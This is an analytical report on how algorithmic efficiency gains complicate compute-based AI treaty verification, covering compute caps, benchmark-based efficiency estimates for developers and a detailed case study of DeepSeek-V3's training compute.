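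Some discoveries are less useful to a cheater with few chips because their gains grow with scale. Suppose a country secretly develops an architecture that improves on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, with a tenfold gain at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about six months, the gain would be close to zero. Inspectors who applied the tenfold figure to a small hidden site would greatly overestimate the threat. But if the country broke out using its declared data centres, it would get most or all of the gain. A small covert project could also still use any technique that works at every scale, along with everything already known about Transformers.

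A cap on compute might also make efficiency grow more slowly than it has historically, since much of the past gain depended on bigger training runs. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold per year when data and model size stay the same. At that rate, it would take more than nine years before an ordinary personal computer could do the training that now needs 16 chips, the limit in the MIRI draft, compared with four years if efficiency tripled each year.

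### Whether a compute cap slows research

Researchers disagree about whether a cap would also slow the discovery of better training methods. Barnett concludes that a cap alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in his catalogue. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

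But the catalogue counts every innovation equally, so a technique that saves 5 percent has the same weight as the Transformer. Barnett suggests future work should estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the efficiency gains from seven techniques, which it divided into those that work at any scale and those that need a lot of compute to show their full benefit. The second group had the largest estimated gains, at 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, based on comparing its training compute with that of earlier translation systems, and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts. Two techniques that work at any scale gave gains of about 1.7-fold each.

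They also trained small models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two techniques they had classed as needing scale reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.52 and 0.67 times the baseline, but left the larger model's nearly unchanged. This fits their theory, although neither technique improved efficiency in these tests. A combination of three techniques they had classed as scale-independent made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient but the larger one only 1.8 times, so the techniques may not divide so cleanly into two groups.

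The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett asks how much hardware researchers used when they first developed a technique, while Gundlach's and Sanderson's teams ask how much a developer needs to benefit from it. The Transformer fits both accounts, since its inventors needed only eight chips but its largest gains came years later in much bigger models. Sanderson's team agrees with Barnett that restricting hardware would not stop progress.

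The main disagreement is whether researchers under a compute cap could recognise a technique that only becomes valuable at scale. Gundlach and colleagues think this would be difficult and that limits on compute could substantially slow progress. Yet their own final experiments showed that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, and took only three days on eight older Nvidia chips, although the researchers already knew what to look for. Small experiments can also mislead. The 2020 scaling study gave developers the wrong advice for large models partly because the models it tested were small.

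A cap may also become more restrictive over time. Barnett found that the FLOP used to develop innovations that required significant computation grew about 2.5-fold per year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, counting all the experiments in a paper. The median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, far above the MIRI draft's limit for unregistered clusters. Researchers might adapt by looking for techniques that need less compute, which would also be the most useful to a small covert project.

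### Estimates published since late 2025

Newer estimates have widened the range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them, and estimates a gain of 16- to 60-fold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and also looks for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. According to Epoch AI's review, this method gave results from 2-fold to 400-fold per year.

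Comparisons of training efficiency often depend on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year. Epoch AI treats results like this as outliers. Its best guess is that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times.

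Catching up can also be easier than moving ahead. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and analysts usually don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the stronger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A country that wanted to build a model stronger than any existing one would have no stronger model to distill.

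*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach a fixed target, GPT-2's loss, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Progress at fixed data and model size | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
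| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gains in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Time to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. A government would have to decide which one resembles its rival's situation, and the choice has a large effect. Country A's breakout would take two years if its recipe stayed the same. If the recipe kept improving, the breakout would take about 17 months at the lowest rate, nine months at Epoch AI's best guess and six and a half months at the highest rate. The gap is even larger for old information. Two years after inspectors last examined a recipe, it might be 2.6 times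 as efficient at the lowest rate or 3,600 times at the highest.

### Whether AI-assisted research has raised the rate

Most of these estimates describe progress that depended on human researchers, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also finds that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

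Neither figure shows that training became more efficient. Developers may write far more code and still have to wait for slow experiments. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues don't report a measured increase in the rate since the middle of that year. They list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, partly because estimates of training compute have been poor since 2024.

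Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how much AI would have to help with research for progress to accelerate without more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Suppose a one-point improvement in models raises research effort by a fraction x. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold per year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency eventually rises by the same fraction. Judging from past models, this adds about 6.5 × x points of capability. Each improvement leads to a larger one if that is more than one point, so the threshold for x is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

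For comparison, Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that its AI, Claude, made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was unclear, which implies that productivity rose by about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, but they also think the benefit per point is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. An acceleration could be brief, however, if AI helped with only some parts of the research, such as raising utilisation, which has a ceiling.

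Scale dependence could limit the effect of automated research under an agreement. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the first scenario, a country with a fixed number of chips can keep raising its models' capability as long as its automated researchers find better recipes. In the second, presented as an extreme case, better recipes stop helping once A exceeds T unless the country gets more chips. A covert project would also have to divide its hidden chips among running the automated researchers, testing their ideas and training the prohibited system.

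## Inferring one developer's efficiency from benchmark scores

A government that knows the field's average rate of progress still doesn't know whether a particular rival is above or below it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared the benchmark scores of 809 language models with their training compute, looking for developers whose models scored better than their compute would predict. They found large differences between developers, but also between models from the same developer.

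### The data and the regression

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Mertens and colleagues added closed models and some of the largest open ones from other sources, including some scores reported by the developers themselves. They calculated training compute with the usual rule, which uses each model's number of parameters and amount of training data. Few sources list the amount of training data, so they collected it by hand from model descriptions and papers. They found it for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the leaderboard's entries. Many of the 809 models are therefore variants of each other, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

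The test is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Mertens and colleagues adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero, then converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)). A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.41 and 90 percent becomes 2.2. On this scale, scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The regression is:

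Log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect is the progress that all developers share, measured by dividing the two and a half years into three periods. The developer effect is the average advantage of one company's models over those of small developers. The model effect is what remains.

All three effects are residuals, like the time trend in Ho and colleagues' regression. Cunningham and colleagues compare this approach to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for, which economists use to estimate productivity. A residual shows that something other than the measured inputs made a difference, but not what it was.

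### From a coefficient to a multiplier

An effect in log-odds means little to an inspector, so Mertens and colleagues convert it into a compute multiplier, M:

M = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds. A developer whose models have log-odds 0.79 higher than expected is therefore doing as well as if it had ten times the compute.

Suppose two models from the same period took the same compute to train, and one scores 50 percent while the other scores 60 percent. The difference is 0.41 in log-odds. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.51, and 10^0.51 is about 3.3, so the second model's training recipe is about 3.3 times as efficient.

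Small changes in a score can greatly change the multiplier. Going from 80 to 85 percent, which a developer might manage by training on similar questions, raises it by a factor of 2.8. The multiplier also depends on the slope, which fell to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the models from major developers. At that slope, the gap between 50 and 60 percent implies that the second recipe is 7.4 times as efficient, rather than 3.3 times.

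### Differences between developers

The effect for the last period is 0.69, which converts to 7.5-fold shared progress since the first period. But the effect for the middle period is almost the same, so the regression shows no further shared progress after mid-2024. Among major developers alone, the gain is about 2.2-fold and is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

The table gives the multipliers for six of the ten developers that the study covers individually. The 95 percent ranges are based on the published standard errors and are somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the slope.

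| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 to 23 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 2 to 22 |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |

DeepSeek's figure is consistent with having no advantage over small developers. OpenAI's range is so wide that the estimate is almost useless, even though OpenAI is one of the companies a rival government would most want to know about. Each figure is also an average over the whole period, so a company that had recently found a much better training recipe would look less efficient than it was.

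Microsoft's figure is much more precise, but it is weak evidence of the company's ability to build frontier models. Microsoft's own models from this period, the Phi series, were mostly small and were trained partly on text that larger models had written. In the full sample, Microsoft is about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. The ratio is about 20 among the smaller half of the major developers' models, and only 1.3 among the larger half. Small models also take few operations to train, so doubling their efficiency saves little computation in absolute terms, and developers can run many more experiments at that size. Mertens and colleagues found only weak evidence that developers of smaller models are generally more efficient.

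The study gives governments a reason not to assume that a rival uses only public methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, and assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms. But it concedes, citing Mertens and colleagues, that leading companies might keep some innovations secret, which would slow the others down.

### What the residual contains

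A high residual can come from something other than a better algorithm. Mertens and colleagues define a company's "secret sauce" to include fine-tuning, high-quality datasets, engineering skill and the use of a stronger model as a teacher.

The study rates Nvidia the most efficient developer. Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 percent, and the study lists its training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the compute used for the first model to reach that score. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained on the larger model's outputs. The listed figure appears to cover only the retraining, so a country without the larger model couldn't have produced Minitron with that little compute.

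Strong scores from Chinese models raise the same problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports two competing explanations for them. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, while industry analysts credited the companies with more efficient ways of processing long texts. Either would raise the residual, but only the more efficient methods would help a country that had lost access to American models.

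The residual also depends on the choice of test. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found 11-fold shared progress instead of 7.5-fold. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis added more private questions and harder software and science tasks to its index. 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on a Chinese news site, that a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked fourth in the world on the old version and several places lower on the new one. The model's recipe and training compute had not changed, but an analyst using the new scores would have judged the recipe less efficient.

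### Errors in training compute

To measure a recipe's efficiency, an analyst also needs to know how much compute it took to train the model. Any error in that number throws off the efficiency estimate by the same factor. If training took three times as much compute as the analyst believed, the recipe is only a third as efficient as it seemed.

Mertens and colleagues probably overestimate the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They put it at 10^25.8 FLOP, almost 20 times the usual estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word fragment, and the higher figure matches a calculation with all 671 billion. Epoch AI's method counts only the active experts, because the others perform no computation.

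The choice greatly changes V3's apparent efficiency. V3 scored 73.2 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. At a slope of 0.79, that difference corresponds to about 220 times as much effective compute. V3's recipe was nearly three times as efficient as Llama 2's if V3 took 80 times as many FLOP to train, and more than 50 times as efficient if it took four times as many. DeepSeek's 2.3-fold average is probably too low if the researchers counted its other mixture-of-experts models in the same way.

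For closed models, analysts often have to guess. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90 percent of the time, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The evidence can be weak. According to Epoch AI's notes on GLM-4, a Chinese model, the developer disclosed the amount of training data, but the parameter count came from a speculative estimate with no source.

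When nothing else is available, Epoch AI estimates the compute a model probably took from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. DeepSeek's training recipe was better than those of the models used for comparison, so DeepSeek-V2 reached its scores with less compute than the method estimated. An analyst who used the estimate to measure DeepSeek's efficiency would find nothing unusual, which is why Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any study that relates scores to compute.

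Another approach is to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it can reproduce. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoned that each parameter can store only a limited amount of information, so a model that reproduces more of these facts must have more parameters. But after other researchers corrected the scoring and removed ambiguous questions, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted that the method can't yet reliably size closed models. Even a correct parameter count would leave the amount of training data unknown.

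### Applying the method to a hidden model

Outsiders cannot run benchmarks on a secret model and do not know how much compute went into training it, so they lack both of the numbers the regression needs.

An agreement could improve the evidence about declared models. Inspectors could test the models under controlled conditions and get the training FLOP from records of chip use, which would remove much of the guesswork. They could also give every model the same practice on a task before testing it, to cancel out tuning for the benchmark. But they would be measuring only the training recipes that a country had chosen to use in public.

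The best available guess for a hidden model's efficiency would be its developer's average, but efficiency varies widely within companies. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of models fall within a factor of 6.4 of their developer's average. On MATH Level 5, the spread was 186-fold, or a factor of nearly 14 either way. Inspectors who knew a developer's average exactly would still face that uncertainty about its next model, and it would carry over into any estimate of breakout time.

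The spread probably exaggerates the uncertainty about a serious national project. It includes models specialised for other tasks, experimental models and mistakes in the compute data. A government building a prohibited system would also use the best training method it had instead of picking one at random. Inspectors should therefore pay more attention to the top of the range than to the middle, and assume a shorter breakout time than the average suggests.

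Even the developer may not know its own efficiency precisely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies report each year how much less compute they need to reach a given level of performance. Accurate figures could require them to train extra models solely for this measurement.

### Compute at the frontier

The study's results for the most capable models give more support to relying on chip counts. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They estimate that the compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold between those periods, far more than shared progress or any company's advantage could contribute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

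This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never disclosed. The study's figure is 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, which is 62 times smaller. Epoch AI also says OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, that gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which falls between the two estimates. At that utilisation, 100,000 H100s would have needed more than three years to reach the study's figure. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that even a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

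The next table shows how much of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would be due to compute under each estimate, if the slope stayed at 0.79.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training FLOP | Share of the improvement due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | 115 percent |
| Hardware, upper end | 5.7 × 10^26 | 89 percent |
| Hardware, lower end | 1.2 × 10^26 | 68 percent |
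| Epoch AI, low-precision | 6.4 × 10^25 | 59 percent |

A share above 100 percent means GPT-4.5 scored worse than expected for its supposed compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4.5 being inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but overestimating its compute would produce the same result. With any of the lower estimates, compute still accounts for most of the improvement.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the closed models whose compute they had taken from outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period. With their figure for V3's compute, about 80 percent of V3's improvement over Llama 2 comes from compute, but with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP the share drops to about a quarter. Correcting the data would also change the slope, so these shares are rough, but the difference still weakens the claim that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of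 frontier performance.

A more basic problem with applying this finding to a treaty is that compute explains so much in the study partly because it varies so much. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If an agreement left two countries with equal numbers of chips, running for the same time at the same utilisation, compute would explain none of the difference between their models. The finding is therefore a good argument for limiting chips, since a country with very few would struggle to reach the frontier. It gives much less support to using a chip count to judge which of two equally equipped rivals is closer to a prohibited system.

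### Newer models

The study's data end in March 2025, just as developers were changing how they train their best models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for reasoning. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although it remained the largest factor.

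Reasoning models have since become standard. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI used these methods to build GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite probably taking less compute to train. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because developers would soon scale up post-training until it also took a large share of their compute.

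A reasoning model's score also depends on how long the tester lets it work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that leading models improved with more computation at inference on all seven of the difficult benchmarks it examined. The gains were large in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity but much smaller in software engineering. Two laboratories that allow the same model different amounts of computation could therefore reach different conclusions about how efficiently it was trained.

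Repeating the MIT study with current models would be hard because the companies disclose so little. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open models had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed ones didn't, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Analysts can still compare developers that release their models openly, as many Chinese companies do, but they have much less data on the leading American ones.

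Some analysts have instead estimated a residual for a whole country. 虎嗅网's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), on a Chinese business site, presents Azhar and Petrovic's findings after a visit to 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. China could deploy about an eighth as much AI computing power as the United States, which should have put its models more than two years behind, but they were only six to eight months behind. The article concludes from this that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. The calculation compares national totals, although more than half of China's computing power was running existing models for users. It also counts anything Chinese developers learned from the outputs of American models as their own efficiency.

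## DeepSeek-V3 and what outsiders could reconstruct

DeepSeek gave outsiders an unusually good chance to measure a developer's efficiency when it released its V3 model in December 2024. It let anyone download the weights (the values of the model's parameters) and published a detailed technical report. The company, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 150 employees at the time. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's share price soon fell by about 17 percent as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

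### What the company disclosed

According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion word fragments. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

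| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek kept costs down by using a mixture of experts, compressing the model's working memory and doing much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. Its engineers also had the chips compute while they exchanged data.

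DeepSeek disclosed less about R1, and its first paper on the model gave no figure for training compute. Later in 2025, the company published a version in *Nature* that put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

### Two calculations of V3's training compute

The usual rule, applied to the active parameters, gives:

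6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 989 trillion operations per second, and the H800's is the same. In May 2025 DeepSeek engineers reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that their chips had reached 38.9 percent of that speed:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.389 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

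The results differ by about 12 percent, probably because the first method ignores attention, the step in which a model relates each fragment to earlier ones. That method implies 222 billion operations per fragment, whereas *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives about 250 billion. With the higher number, the first method also produces 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inputs all come from DeepSeek and overlap. The engineers' utilisation figure matches the result of multiplying the fragments processed per day, about 273 billion, by the operations per fragment, so the second calculation depends on the same data as the first. An analyst in December 2024, who didn't yet have that figure, could have assumed a typical utilisation of 30 to 50 percent and obtained a range of 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That would have been a more independent check, and the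 first estimate falls within that range.

Outsiders could verify the model's size from its weights. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published within days of R1's release, multiplied the dimensions in the model's configuration file and found that the experts alone hold about 653 billion parameters. Nobody could verify the amount of training data this way. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much data in the stated hours, its chips would have run at 78 percent of their 16-bit peak. That would be extraordinary for 16-bit training, but the chips' 8-bit peak is twice as high, so the hardware doesn't strictly rule it out.

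Even at full 8-bit speed with no time lost, 2.664 million chip-hours allow at most 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but outsiders had to trust DeepSeek's count of the hours.

Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs. It estimated utilisation at only 23 percent and was instead puzzled by how expensive the run had been. That figure isn't comparable with DeepSeek's 39 percent, because Epoch AI used the 8-bit peak and mistakenly assumed a slower version of the H800. The mistake didn't affect its estimate of training compute, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which didn't depend on the chip.

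Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was less accurate. It knew roughly how many training steps DeepSeek had taken and how long the model's answers were, but not how many answers the model produced at each step. It took those numbers from an earlier DeepSeek paper, estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the main stage, and guessed that all the training after V3 had cost around $1 million. The cost reported in *Nature* was less than a third of that. Epoch AI had warned that its assumption about the answers was the largest source of uncertainty.

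### How V3 compares with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest open model of 2024 is the natural comparison because Meta also published its parameter count, amount of training data and chip-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute, and Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's documentation for the model family, gives the chip-hours.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
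|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Parameters used per fragment | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Fragments of training data | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| MMLU-Pro score, from the developer | 75.9 | 73.3 |

V3 scored slightly higher than Meta's model with 11.5 times fewer operations and 11 times fewer chip-hours, so on this test DeepSeek's recipe was at least 11 times as efficient as Meta's. By the six-times rule, both developers ran their chips at about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is why the two ratios are so close. DeepSeek's advantage therefore came from needing fewer operations, mostly because V3 uses so few of its parameters at a time.

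The comparison is rough because the companies ran their own tests and Meta had chosen a simpler design without experts to keep training stable. DeepSeek also used a reasoning model from the R1 series to post-train V3. R1's training later turned out to have cost $294,000, far more than the $10,000 that DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training, so the published total evidently leaves out the cost of training the R1-series model.

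Suppose a government in late 2024 knew that DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048 H800s and used a breakout calculation to estimate how soon the company could match Llama 3.1 405B. Using Meta's chip-hours, it would have predicted nearly 21 months, about 11 times longer than the roughly 57 days of computing DeepSeek needed.

### Whether V3 broke the trend

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular view at the time that DeepSeek was so efficient that the world no longer needed more computing power. Others thought the numbers were too good to be true. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reports that some Silicon Valley figures questioned the company's claims, and presents the *Nature* paper as vindicating the company. Both groups thought a model this good should have cost much more.

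Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, disagreed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier. He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold per year, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, a gap he valued at a factor of two in cost. A model of V3's quality could therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet without beating the trend.

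Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was five to six times cheaper, a slightly smaller drop than expected from the trend. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 2.7-fold annual gain and a gap of one year, the expected drop would be 5.4-fold, almost exactly what DeepSeek achieved.

Compared with Meta's Llama 3.1, however, V3 was well ahead of the trend. At fourfold per year, efficiency should have improved 1.8-fold in the five months between the two models, but the difference was more than 11-fold. Whether DeepSeek broke the trend therefore depends on which company's training methods are used for comparison. Anthropic's were probably much better than Meta's, but Anthropic had kept them secret. Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. If so, those companies had comparable methods in mid-2024,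 and an analyst who relied on published models would have underestimated their efficiency as well as DeepSeek's.

Amodei had an interest in the conclusion, because he ran a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Readers also couldn't check his calculation, because the essay doesn't give Sonnet's exact cost. But the reasoning is sound if the inputs are right, and Patel and colleagues reached a similar view without relying on Sonnet's cost. They pointed out that people were comparing V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already seven months old. They still credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and capability.

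The US government could ask American companies for the private reference point that the public lacked, but it would need their cooperation and some knowledge of the Chinese recipe it wanted to judge. Even the expected rate of progress allows for surprises. Amodei says that leading companies often find improvements worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold.

### The cost of a run and the cost of a recipe

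In much of the argument about whether V3 really cost $6 million, people confused the cost of the final run with the cost of learning how to do it. Patel and colleagues compare the published figure to the cost of one part on a product's bill of materials. A team needed several months and many experiments to develop the compressed working memory alone. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the general procedure, in which the engineers tried each technique on small models, tuned it briefly at a larger scale and then combined everything in a single full run. They tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3.

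Estimates of DeepSeek's total resources are far above the cost of that final run. Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Many of the others were H20s, a weaker version for the Chinese market. They estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs. If they were right about the H800s and H100s, those 20,000 chips could have done V3's entire training in about six days, and DeepSeek could have used them to run many experiments in the rest of the year.

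These estimates were uncertain. Amodei repeated the figure of 50,000 but said nobody could be certain of it. American officials suspected that DeepSeek held H100s in violation of export controls, while Nvidia said the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the rules banned them. Patel and colleagues suggested that the first R1 paper omitted its compute because disclosing it would have shown that the company owned more chips than it implied. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips, which doesn't support this suggestion but also doesn't reveal how many it owned. Outsiders also disagreed about the type of chip. In February 2025, *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy*, from the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, stated that V3 ran mainly on A100s, an older chip, although DeepSeek's report had named the H800 two months earlier.

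DeepSeek had published its training methods but no inventory of its hardware, so outsiders knew its efficiency better than its chip count. Under a treaty, they could expect the reverse.

Breakout time depends partly on what a country already knows. A country that already has a better training recipe needs only the final run, while one that doesn't must also run experiments to find it. DeepSeek's publications spared other developers many of those experiments, and Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy the improvements almost immediately.

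### If DeepSeek had published nothing

Close observers had some warning of V3. DeepSeek had described its compressed working memory in a May 2024 paper on V2, and SemiAnalysis had been writing about the company for months. Amodei says that Anthropic noticed V3 as soon as it came out. But most people paid attention only after R1, when a report with all the main figures had already been public for about a month. All of these warnings came from material DeepSeek had chosen to release.

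If DeepSeek had released V3's weights without the report, analysts would have known the number of parameters but would have had to guess the amount of training data. Guesses from 5 to 30 trillion tokens would have put the training compute between 1.1 × 10^24 and 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Analysts could also have studied the architecture, which accounts for much of V3's efficiency.

Had DeepSeek offered V3 only as an online service, analysts would have had little beyond its test scores and its price. If V3 had been trained as efficiently as Llama 3.1 405B, its scores would have required around 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice what the reported chip-hours allow even at full 8-bit speed, so an analyst who also knew the hours would have had good reason to suspect hidden chips, though more efficient training could have produced the same scores. The price wouldn't have settled the question. R1 cost users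 $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's similar o1, but Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

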